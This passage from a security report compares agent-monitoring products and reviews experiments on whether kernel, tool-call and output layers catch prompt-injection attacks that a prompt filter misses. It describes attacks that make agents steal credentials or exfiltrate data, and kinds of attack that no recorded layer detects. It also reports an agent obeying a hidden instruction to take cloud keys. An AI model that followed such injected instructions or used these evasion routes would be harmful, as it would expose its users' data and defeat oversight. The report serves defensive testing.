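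For agents managed through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for administering agents, Defender can also record activity that raised no alert. The records show whether an agent, a model or a tool was called, and whether a tool call went through a developer's library, a gateway or an MCP server. Investigators need to write queries by hand to reconstruct the order of an agent's actions from these records, and Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* rates the effort as medium. They can turn a query that proves useful into a permanent detection rule.

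Another table contains repeated snapshots of each agent's settings. Microsoft's sample query returns the newest snapshot, which is suitable for an inventory. An investigator needs the last snapshot from before the attack, because someone may have changed the agent's tools or permissions since then.

In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating these records. The investigator first checks who used the AI system, when, and through which service, then looks at what data the system accessed. Only in that context does the investigator consider alerts, such as those for injection attempts. This order makes sense because metadata is easier to search than prompts and covers sessions without an alert. For the support ticket, these steps would lead to the right session and the database, but the investigator would still need the stored text to find the instruction.

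### Wiz

*AI Runtime Threat Detection*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes detectors for the model's inputs and outputs, for the workload (the programs running on the customer's machines) and for the cloud account. The software puts all three on one graph, where the main link connects the agent's process to the cloud identity it uses. In the support-ticket attack, this would help connect the credential read to the identity lookup two seconds later.

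The company's example resembles that attack. In it, someone tells a public agent to download and run a script that tries to steal credentials and open a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that gives the attacker a command line. Later signals include an identity lookup, a database export to outside storage and DNS queries for known malicious domains.

Wiz argues that a filter on the prompt can't judge this request, because the harmful part is in a script that the model hasn't read. The argument is sound and applies to any agent that may run downloaded code. The example is weaker evidence for the product, because Wiz doesn't explain how the graph establishes that a particular prompt started a particular process. A tag that marks a process as belonging to an AI agent doesn't show which prompt started it.

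### Datadog

Datadog's AI Guard checks prompts, responses and tool calls while an agent runs, and can block them. In an example from Levine, Lejeail and Mooney's article, an attacker asks a support agent for another customer's payment details. AI Guard can evaluate the request together with the resulting tool call, and stop the call before the customer database returns anything.

One of Datadog's detections looks for sessions that contain both a prompt flagged as attempted data theft and sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues limited the detection to credentials and some kinds of personal data, because agents routinely handle ordinary email addresses. They say a match gives responders a possible path to investigate but doesn't prove that any data got out. For proof, responders need another record, such as a network request to an unauthorised destination.

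This detection would have missed the support-ticket attack because it requires a flagged prompt, and the ticket scored below the alert threshold. Datadog also leaves the customer's team to connect the agent's trace to identity and cloud audit logs.

### Sysdig AI Defense

Sysdig AI Defense combines kernel records with records from inside the agent's software, which include each tool, its arguments and its target. According to Help Net Security, the product checks an action against the company's policy and allows it, holds it for approval or blocks it. If a forbidden action gets past the check, the product stops the process. Policies start in alert mode, and the customer decides when to enforce them.

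The product also rates the severity of a credential read by what the credential gives access to. It may treat reading a test system's key as routine, but it treats reading a key that administers the production systems as serious. A rule like this could hold the credential read at 4 s in the support-ticket attack, whatever score the prompt filter gave the ticket.

Sysdig shows each session as a graph that pairs what the agent reported with what happened on the machine, and it treats a mismatch between them as a detection. Mismatches are hard to define because a single logged action often starts several processes.

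CrowdStrike, another security company, demonstrated a similar check on stage on 1 September 2026. Churchill (2026) reports in *The agent was told to take the keys* that a Claude Code agent obeyed a hidden instruction to steal cloud credentials, and that CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian blocked the tool call. One successful demonstration by the vendor is weak evidence of how often the product would succeed in ordinary use.

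### Comparing the products

Any function marked "not specified" may still exist, so a buyer should ask the vendor about it.

| | Microsoft Defender | Wiz | Datadog AI Guard | Sysdig AI Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Prompts, tool calls, computers, identities, email, cloud | Model input and output, workload, cloud | Prompts, responses, tool calls | Agent software, kernel, reach of credentials |
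| Key for joining | User identifier and address if developers supply them; full grouping rule not specified | Process and its cloud identity | Session and trace | Session; exact key not specified |
| Agents | Copilot, Copilot Studio, Foundry, two local coding agents, others through Agent 365 | Cloud workloads; no list of agents | Agents that developers have connected to AI Guard | Includes Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor |
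| Blocks or alerts | Both, depending on the agent | Alerts; blocking not specified | Both | Both; can also hold an action for approval |
| Prompt text kept | Segments in alerts if switched on; full text through Purview | Not specified | In traces; retention time not specified | Not specified |
| Published detection test | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| Status | Several agent functions in preview | Not specified | Not specified | Generally available |

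None of these vendors' descriptions cites an independent comparison of detection rates or gives the vendor's own rate with a method others could repeat. The table therefore shows what the products are supposed to do, but not which one catches more attacks or raises fewer false alarms.

### One suite, an existing SIEM or home-built links

A single suite is most attractive to a company whose agents, accounts and computers already use one vendor's products, because the vendor then maintains the common field names and most of the joins. Microsoft claims that user details passed with a model call are ready to search in Sentinel, its SIEM, with no extra work, but this is true only if the company's developers filled in the optional fields correctly.

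Even with a suite, the customer therefore still has to do some of the linking. The other drawback is that an agent the vendor doesn't support may appear only as an ordinary process with a network connection, so the reconstruction of an attack that passes through it will have a gap.

Price probably matters less than either problem. Microsoft has listed its Azure AI protection at $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens, with no charge for Foundry agents. At that price, 10 billion tokens a month would cost $8,000, plus Purview licences and analysts' time.

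A company with agents from several suppliers may do better to send all their records to the SIEM it already has. This keeps the evidence together, but someone has to collect and match it. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* takes usage metadata from Microsoft's audit logs and prompts from a separate tool for legal searches. The team then has to join the two. In arguing for Sentinel, Microsoft lists the work that another SIEM requires for Azure applications: extracting the user's details from the application's own logs, collecting the model logs separately, writing the rules that match them, and tracking which names refer to the same account. These tasks are all real, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in making them sound hard.

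Sentinel customers have to do some of the same work. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Previews Copilot Data Connector for Sentinel to Strengthen AI-Aware Security Monitoring* (2026) reported in February that the connector for Copilot records was still in public preview. In November, Microsoft made core SIEM functions generally available inside Defender, but the full set and 90 days of built-in retention remained in preview. That retention period would be long enough to trace the theft back to an instruction that had been in an agent's memory for three weeks.

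A company has the most control when it builds the links itself. For example, it can make its agent write the process number into every tool-call record, which no outside product can do for a custom agent without access to its code. But even a simple join is easy to get wrong. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes a sample Defender query for finding employees who may be sending company data to outside AI services. The query joins connections to those services with events on sensitive files if both involve the same user and device and are at most four hours apart.

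The query compares only the latest connection and the latest file event for each user on a device. Suppose someone copies a password file at 9:00, connects to a chatbot at 9:05 and uses the chatbot again at 17:00. The query compares 9:00 with 17:00 and drops the pair. But it returns an employee who edits a payroll file in the morning and asks a chatbot for a recipe three hours later. Raae_ and Chavarria recommend testing every query in one's own system because field names can differ between customers. A planted example like the 9:05 connection would be a good test case.

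For most companies, a mix of bought and in-house parts seems best. Kernel sensors and checks on tool calls are hard to build and maintain, so it makes sense to buy them. The company's agents should write its own identifiers into every record, and the raw records should go to a store that the company can search without the vendor. The company can then replace a product and still investigate old incidents.

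### Questions for a trial

A product trial can begin with the vendor's test alerts. Microsoft runs a workshop in which participants trigger alerts for a jailbreak attempt, a phishing address and a suspicious client program, then practise correlating them. This confirms that alerts arrive, but measuring how many attacks the product misses requires a proper detection test.

To check the links, the buyer can stage a harmless version of the support-ticket attack, with a fake credential and an invented database, and get answers to these questions:

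- Do the ticket, the shell command, the credential read and the export appear in one incident? Which shared field supports each link?
- What remains of the incident if the prompt filter raises no alert?
- If two employees use the same agent at the same time, does the product keep their sessions apart?
- Can an analyst read the full ticket, for how long, and who else can read it?
- Does the product check commands that an agent's software runs while it is still preparing the prompt, as in the malicious skill that Datadog reproduced?
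- What does the product record for an agent that it doesn't support?
- Who gets a warning if a sensor stops, a connection fails or a developer misspells a field?
- How many alerts does a normal week of work produce in audit mode, and how long does each take to review?
- Which of the functions in the trial are in preview, and which need another licence?
- Can the company export the raw records with their original identifiers, including after the contract ends?

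## Testing whether more layers catch what a prompt filter misses

None of the four vendors cites a test showing that its extra layers catch attacks that get past a prompt filter. Several research groups published relevant experiments in 2026, but most measured something slightly different.

### Added catches at a fixed false-alarm rate

For a company that already has a prompt filter, the useful number is the share of the filter's missed attacks that another layer catches. If the filter misses *M* attacks and the other layer catches *A* of them, the added-catch rate is

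*A*/*M*.

The test has to compare the filter alone with the filter plus a second layer at the same total false-alarm rate, because a filter can always catch more attacks with a lower threshold. If a company can review 100 false alarms a day, both setups should produce 100 a day. If the two layers together produce 200, the company might have caught as many attacks by lowering the threshold of the filter alone.

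Two layers can miss the same attacks, so their separate detection rates don't determine the added-catch rate, the share of the filter's misses that the second layer catches. Suppose the filter misses 40% of attacks and a kernel detector misses 30%. If the filter also misses everything the kernel detector misses, the added-catch rate is only 25%. If no attack gets past both, it is 100%.

In general, if the layers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the attacks, the share *b* that both miss satisfies

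max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂),

and the added-catch rate is 1 − *b*/*m*₁. The only way to find *b* is to run both layers on the same attacks and count.

Many experiments instead report AUROC, which summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including those with far more false alarms than anyone would accept. A higher AUROC is evidence that some records contain useful information, but it can't be converted into the number of additional attacks that more layers would catch.

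### The ACE experiment

In September 2026, King and colleagues published the largest of these experiments on kernel evidence. They ran it on ACE, their collection of 4,047 sessions. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code.

ACE has 17 threat models, each a combination of how the attack arrives and what it tries to do. Attacks arrive through tampered MCP servers, files, web pages, memory files, retrieved documents, chains of tool calls or the user's own request. King and colleagues made the tampered servers by altering the source code of 31 real third-party servers. They sorted the attacks into 12 types by observable effects, and grouped the types into seven families.

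The researchers counted 1,358 sessions as malicious and 2,293 as harmless. They left out the other 396 because the agent had used the poisoned item but the expected effect didn't appear.

Each detector used three views of the evidence:

- The application view contains the tool descriptions, the user's prompt, and the agent's messages and tool calls.
- The kernel view contains a summary of the session's system calls, such as the number of process starts, file accesses and connections.
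- The combined view contains both.

Four of the ten detectors take numbers as input. AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many small decision trees, while TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained models for tables. All four received 29 measurements from the application records and 57 from the kernel records. The other six detectors are language models that received the evidence as text. King and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on ACE and gave three larger Qwen3 models written descriptions of attacks and 14 labelled examples.

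King and colleagues tested the detectors on both familiar and unseen attacks. In the familiar test, every attack type appeared in both the training and test sessions. In the unseen test, they removed one of the seven attack families from training, then tested the detectors on that family and on harmless sessions from the same tools. They repeated this for each family.

The combined view was best for all ten detectors on familiar attacks and for seven of the ten on unseen families. The table gives the AUROC on unseen families.

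| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
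| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

XGBoost's score rose from 0.750 with its best single view to 0.850 with both, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.043 to 0.157. Llama had the highest score in the table with kernel evidence alone, but adding the application records lowered its score substantially.

The evidence that kernel records add something to application records is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. The combined view beat the application view for all ten detectors, and every confidence interval for the difference was above zero. When the combined view was compared with the kernel view, the interval was above zero for only four detectors. It was below zero for Llama, meaning the kernel view did better, and included zero for the other five. These results support adding a kernel sensor at a company that already records prompts.

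XGBoost scored 0.922 on familiar attacks with application records, 0.931 with kernel records and 0.988 with both. Performance was worse on unseen attack families in all three cases, and the drop was largest with application records alone and smallest with both. A company that tests only on attacks similar to its training data would get an inflated result whichever records it used.

### Which attacks each layer reveals

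Detector performance varies widely by attack type, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the ten detectors' mean AUROC for seven of the 12 types. These results are for familiar attacks, so they are probably optimistic.

| Attack type | Application | Kernel | Combined | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through logs | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 244 |
| Poisoning of audit logs | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 11 |
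| Tampering with a tool's input format | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 | 85 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 | 227 |
| Injection through tool descriptions | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 113 |
| Injection through retrieved references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 | 53 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 | 29 |

In silent exfiltration, a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log. Neither action appears in the agent's transcript, so detectors given only application records did little better than guessing. The tampered MCP package is the same kind of attack.

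Injection through retrieved references has the opposite pattern because it changes text and needs no unusual process, file access or connection. A company that replaced its prompt records with a kernel sensor would get worse at detecting this kind of injection.

The combined view was best for 11 of the 12 types and only 0.006 behind the best view for silent exfiltration. Some of these results depend on few sessions, especially the audit log result, which is based on 11 malicious sessions.

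### Kernel sensors with ordinary server rules

King and colleagues also tested the default server rules of Falco, an open-source security tool for Linux, by counting how many different rules each session triggered. The AUROC was 0.565 on familiar attacks and 0.572 on unseen ones, barely better than guessing.

With a plain prompt and no examples, the three Qwen3 models scored between 0.502 and 0.520 on unseen attacks with the combined view. Adding attack descriptions and labelled examples from other attack families raised the scores to between 0.723 and 0.829. A company that only asks a language model whether its logs look suspicious may therefore get almost no useful detection.

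Counts of events were also more useful than their order. Four models that King and colleagues trained on the full stream of system calls scored between 0.517 and 0.578 on unseen attacks, while a model trained on a short summary scored 0.836. This limits what ACE can establish about attack reconstruction. The combined view includes two sets of measurements from the same session but doesn't link particular prompts to particular processes. The results support collecting both kinds of record, but they don't show that building a causal graph improves detection.

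### Transfer to another agent

King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, in their own simple agent program. They tested one detector of each kind after training or prompting it with ACE sessions.

| Detector and view | AUROC on the new agent |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, combined | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel | 0.849 |
| XGBoost, combined | 0.842 |
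| TabPFN, combined | 0.662 |

TabPFN's drop is a useful warning because it had been the best of the four number-based detectors on ACE's unseen families. King and colleagues traced the drop to one measurement, the number of paths a session uses under `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Claude Code always writes there, but the new program didn't in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN had apparently learned a pattern in Claude Code's file use that was unrelated to attacks.

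Qwen's score of 0.998 is far above the 0.81 to 0.84 it scored on ACE, so the new sessions were probably easier for it to classify. The test also used familiar attack families, whereas a company that adopts a new agent could face new attacks at the same time.

### How far ACE answers the question

Unlike a commercial prompt filter, which reads only incoming text, the application view includes the agent's tool calls and their results. But the number-based detectors received only measurements such as prompt length and the number of tool errors, so they couldn't use most of the wording that a filter reads. A trained filter might do better or worse than 0.703, and King and colleagues' results don't show how many of its misses the kernel records would reveal.

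The labels also favour kernel evidence to some extent. A session counted as malicious only if the records contained the attack's effect. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, King and colleagues looked for that effect only in the system calls, which the kernel detectors also use. For another 57, they looked at least partly in the application records. The remaining 14 had no effect that either layer could record.

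King and colleagues checked this by keeping only the 239 malicious sessions whose main effect appeared in the application records or in both layers. On unseen families, the kernel view still beat the application view for TabPFN, TabICL and the fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned models' lead grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42. The labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the check doesn't remove the problem, because the 239 sessions include attacks with effects in both layers.

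The language models could also have learned to spot attacks by their network addresses. Their kernel summary listed the exact addresses that a session contacted, and ACE's attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation and testing, which normal traffic rarely uses. XGBoost received only counts, so its gain from 0.750 to 0.850 can't come from this shortcut. That gain is probably the safest figure to rely on, even though Llama's is higher.

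Other features of ACE differ from a company's normal traffic:

- About 35% of the sessions in the tests on unseen families were malicious, whereas attacks in a real company are likely to be rare.
- Of the 2,293 harmless sessions, 1,002 had a poisoned item loaded that the agent never used. A test with only clean sessions might give a different score.
- A fake network accepted every outside connection, so the system calls differ from those of a real attack whose connection fails.

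### AScope and AlignmentCheck on the same evidence

An experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to counting the additional attacks caught. They compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, a detector that checks whether an agent's behaviour still serves the user's goal, on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the sessions contain no real operating-system events. Both detectors received the same application records and used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

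After one session failed to run in AlignmentCheck, 645 remained. The attack had succeeded in 288 of them.

| | Attacks caught, out of 288 | False alarms, out of 357 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 284 | 35 (9.8%) | 89.0% |
| AScope | 284 | 81 (22.7%) | 77.8% |

AScope and AlignmentCheck disagreed on 46 sessions, all of them false alarms by AScope, so they caught the same 284 attacks and missed the same four. A company already using AlignmentCheck would have caught no more attacks by adding AScope and would have had 46 more false alarms to review.

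The difference was largest in the simulated Slack workspace. Of the 29 sessions there in which no attack succeeded, AScope flagged 18 and AlignmentCheck flagged two. Many of these false alarms came from injections the agent had ignored.

This result doesn't contradict ACE, because Cai and colleagues had no kernel records to add and tested a more elaborate analysis of the same evidence. There was also little room for improvement, since AlignmentCheck had missed only four attacks, and every attack used the same style of injection.

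Cai and colleagues' ten scenarios with kernel records gave a more favourable result. AScope's recall for nodes was 76.4%, compared with 30.6% for Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. However, Qwen3Guard was not designed to identify processes and files, and the scenarios included no harmless sessions.

### Stacked text filters

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) reports numbers that can be used to calculate an added-catch rate. It tests a programming tutor against attempts to make it reveal full solutions. The defence has four layers: a list of 30 text patterns, checks on the structure of the output, separation of the student's text from the instructions, and a check for repeated attempts in a session.

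The test had 369 injections and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic. The text patterns alone blocked 112 injections and missed 257. All four layers together blocked 198, so the other layers added 86 catches:

86/257 ≈ 33%.

Neither version blocked any of the 111 harmless questions, but with so few questions, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. The check for repeated attempts contributed nothing because each test was a single message.

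A better single layer did more than the whole stack. Maiorano also tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails.

| Defence | Injections blocked, out of 369 | Harmless questions blocked, out of 111 | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 112 | 0 | 0.03 ms |
| All four layers | 198 | 0 | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 219 | 0 | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 360 | 0 | 1.7 s |
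| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 369 | 18 | 1.5 s |

Prompt Guard matches the four layers without false alarms at a threshold of 0.05, although Maiorano claims that it can't. NeMo Guardrails in its permissive setting is the most accurate option, but its delay of more than a second and the price of its model calls would rule it out for some uses. A company should therefore compare adding a layer with buying a better filter.

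Catching more injections also doesn't always prevent more harm. Maiorano sent the 171 injections that had passed all four layers to a real tutor model. None produced a solution, because the model provider's own filter stopped 71 and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. The provider's filter and the tutor might also have stopped the 86 injections that the added layers caught, in which case blocking them earlier made no difference to the outcome.

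### An output filter that stopped every leak

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single layer of defense did as well as the full stack. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker learned from the chatbot's replies and continued for up to 500 rounds of ten attempts.

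An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt allowed no leaks. Every other defence, when used alone, leaked secrets in fewer than 300 rounds. Combining all the defences also produced no leaks, so the other layers added nothing measurable to the output filter. The researchers report this result for 15,000 attacks in six runs, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. The 15,000 figure fits three runs of one configuration.

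With the output filter removed from the full stack, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The severity scores of these leaks were too low for any to contain a full secret, so the remaining layers reduced the damage even though they didn't prevent every leak.

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and be counted as harmless, which Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They report no false-alarm rate, and a filter this strict could block an ordinary reply that repeated a phrase from the instructions.

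The result also applies to secrets in a chatbot's replies, but an agent has other ways to send data out. In the support-ticket attack, the database leaves through a cloud call and the agent's reply can be a normal summary, so an output filter on replies would catch nothing. The equivalent control for an agent would check the data and destination of every outgoing tool call, as well as the network traffic of the programs that those calls start.

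### Layers that cover different routes

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 prompts for each. The attacks came through the user's message, tool outputs or messages between agents, or they manipulated the agent that coordinates the others.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
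|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The figures are the attacks' success rates, with each defence added to the system-prompt rules. Signed messages nearly stopped attacks through messages between agents but did nothing against attacks through tool outputs. The text checks worked against attacks through tool outputs but not against those through messages between agents. With the best single defence, the overall success rate, weighted by the number of attack types, is still about 18%, so combining the defences is clearly better.

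Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 31.2% before adding all four defences and 4.2% after. Their figures by category average 3.2%, but either result would be a large improvement. The prompts were fixed during the final test and the three models dated from 2024, so the rates could be quite different with current models and adaptive attackers.

The full stack's false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the researchers don't report it. The text classifier alone wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless items. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical workflow, about 29% of harmless workflows would have at least one false alarm.

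### When every layer fails

Extra layers don't help when none of them records the attack. King and colleagues identify three kinds of attack that leave no sign in the application or kernel records they collected: a tool that changes only the content it returns, signals hidden in the timing of calls, and data hidden in spaces and line breaks. A third detector using the same records would miss these too. Detecting them requires new evidence, such as from comparing the tool's answer with a trusted copy of the data.

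Layers can also fail together because they interpret the same evidence in the same way, as AScope and AlignmentCheck did with the four attacks they both missed. This is more likely when the layers use the same language model. Attackers have also defeated two layers by optimising against both at once, including in Deep and colleagues' experiment with a two-part input filter.

For this reason, at least one layer should limit what the agent can do whether or not any detector flags an attack. Under Paul and Nandy's role permissions, for example, an agent that retrieves documents can't run code even when it follows an injected instruction. If the support agent's credential didn't allow database exports, the export would fail even if both the prompt filter and the kernel detector missed the attack.

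### A test protocol

A company can run a controlled test on its own agents to measure how many attacks additional layers catch that a prompt filter misses. The test should use an isolated copy of the system with fake credentials and invented data, as ACE did.

1. **Record every layer in the same sessions.** The filter should log its score without blocking anything. If it blocks a session, the later layers have no events to examine, and nobody can tell whether they would have caught the attack.
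2. **Establish the outcome independently.** The test needs a record that no detector uses, such as a log kept by the fake storage service that receives the stolen data. This avoids the overlap between labels and evidence in ACE.
3. **Match the harmless work to the attacks.** Both groups should use the same agent, tools, accounts and kinds of task. The harmless group should include backups, permission checks and documents that contain ordinary instructions. Sessions in which the agent ignored an injection should form a separate group.
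4. **Keep whole attack families out of training.** The company should also leave out the harmless sessions from the tools those attacks use. If it runs several kinds of agent, it should train on one and test on another as well.
5. **Set the thresholds on separate sessions.** The filter alone and the full stack should have the same target for total false alarms.
6. **Let testers adapt to the full stack.** They should learn the verdict after each attempt and have a fixed number of attempts. The report should say how the results changed with persistence. One of Deep and colleagues' defences had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277, by which time nearly everything had leaked.
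7. **Remove one layer at a time.** A layer whose removal changes neither the catches nor the severity of the harm may not be worth its false alarms.

The company should also record when each alert arrived. In the support-ticket attack, an alert at the credential read leaves 36 seconds to stop the export, while one after 40 seconds is too late to stop it and can only prompt an investigation.

King and colleagues estimate that repeating ACE's recordings and main detector tests would cost between $1,464 and $8,545. A company testing two detectors on one agent would need far less computing, though staff time would add to the cost.

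### A worked count

In this invented example, a test has 200 successful attacks from unseen families and 2,000 harmless sessions. The company set all thresholds using other sessions, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The prompt filter alone catches 120 attacks, misses 80 and raises 20 false alarms.

To add a kernel detector without increasing total false alarms, the company raises the filter's threshold. The filter now raises 11 false alarms and catches 112 attacks. The kernel detector also raises 11 false alarms, but two are on sessions that the filter flagged, so the total is still 20. The kernel detector catches 90 attacks, 58 of which the filter also catches.

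The two layers together catch

112 + 90 − 58 = 144 attacks.

Comparing each attack with its result under the original filter gives a more complete account:

| | Stack catches it | Stack misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter catches it | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Original filter misses it | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The added-catch rate is 30/80 = 37.5%. The stack also misses six attacks that the original filter caught, because of the higher threshold, so the net gain is 24 attacks. Leaving out those six would overstate the second layer's benefit.

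McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, compares the 30 gains with the six losses. If the stack and the original filter were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the added-catch rate runs from about 28% to 48%.

These calculations assume the attacks are independent. If the 200 sessions come from 20 attack designs repeated ten times each, the uncertainty is larger than calculated, and the company should calculate the interval by resampling whole designs, as King and colleagues did for ACE.

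The false-alarm rate also needs an interval. Twenty false alarms in 2,000 sessions are consistent with a true rate between about 0.65% and 1.54%. At 10,000 harmless sessions a day, that would mean 65 to 154 false alarms. If the company can review only 100, it should run the stack on more harmless sessions before relying on the 1% figure.
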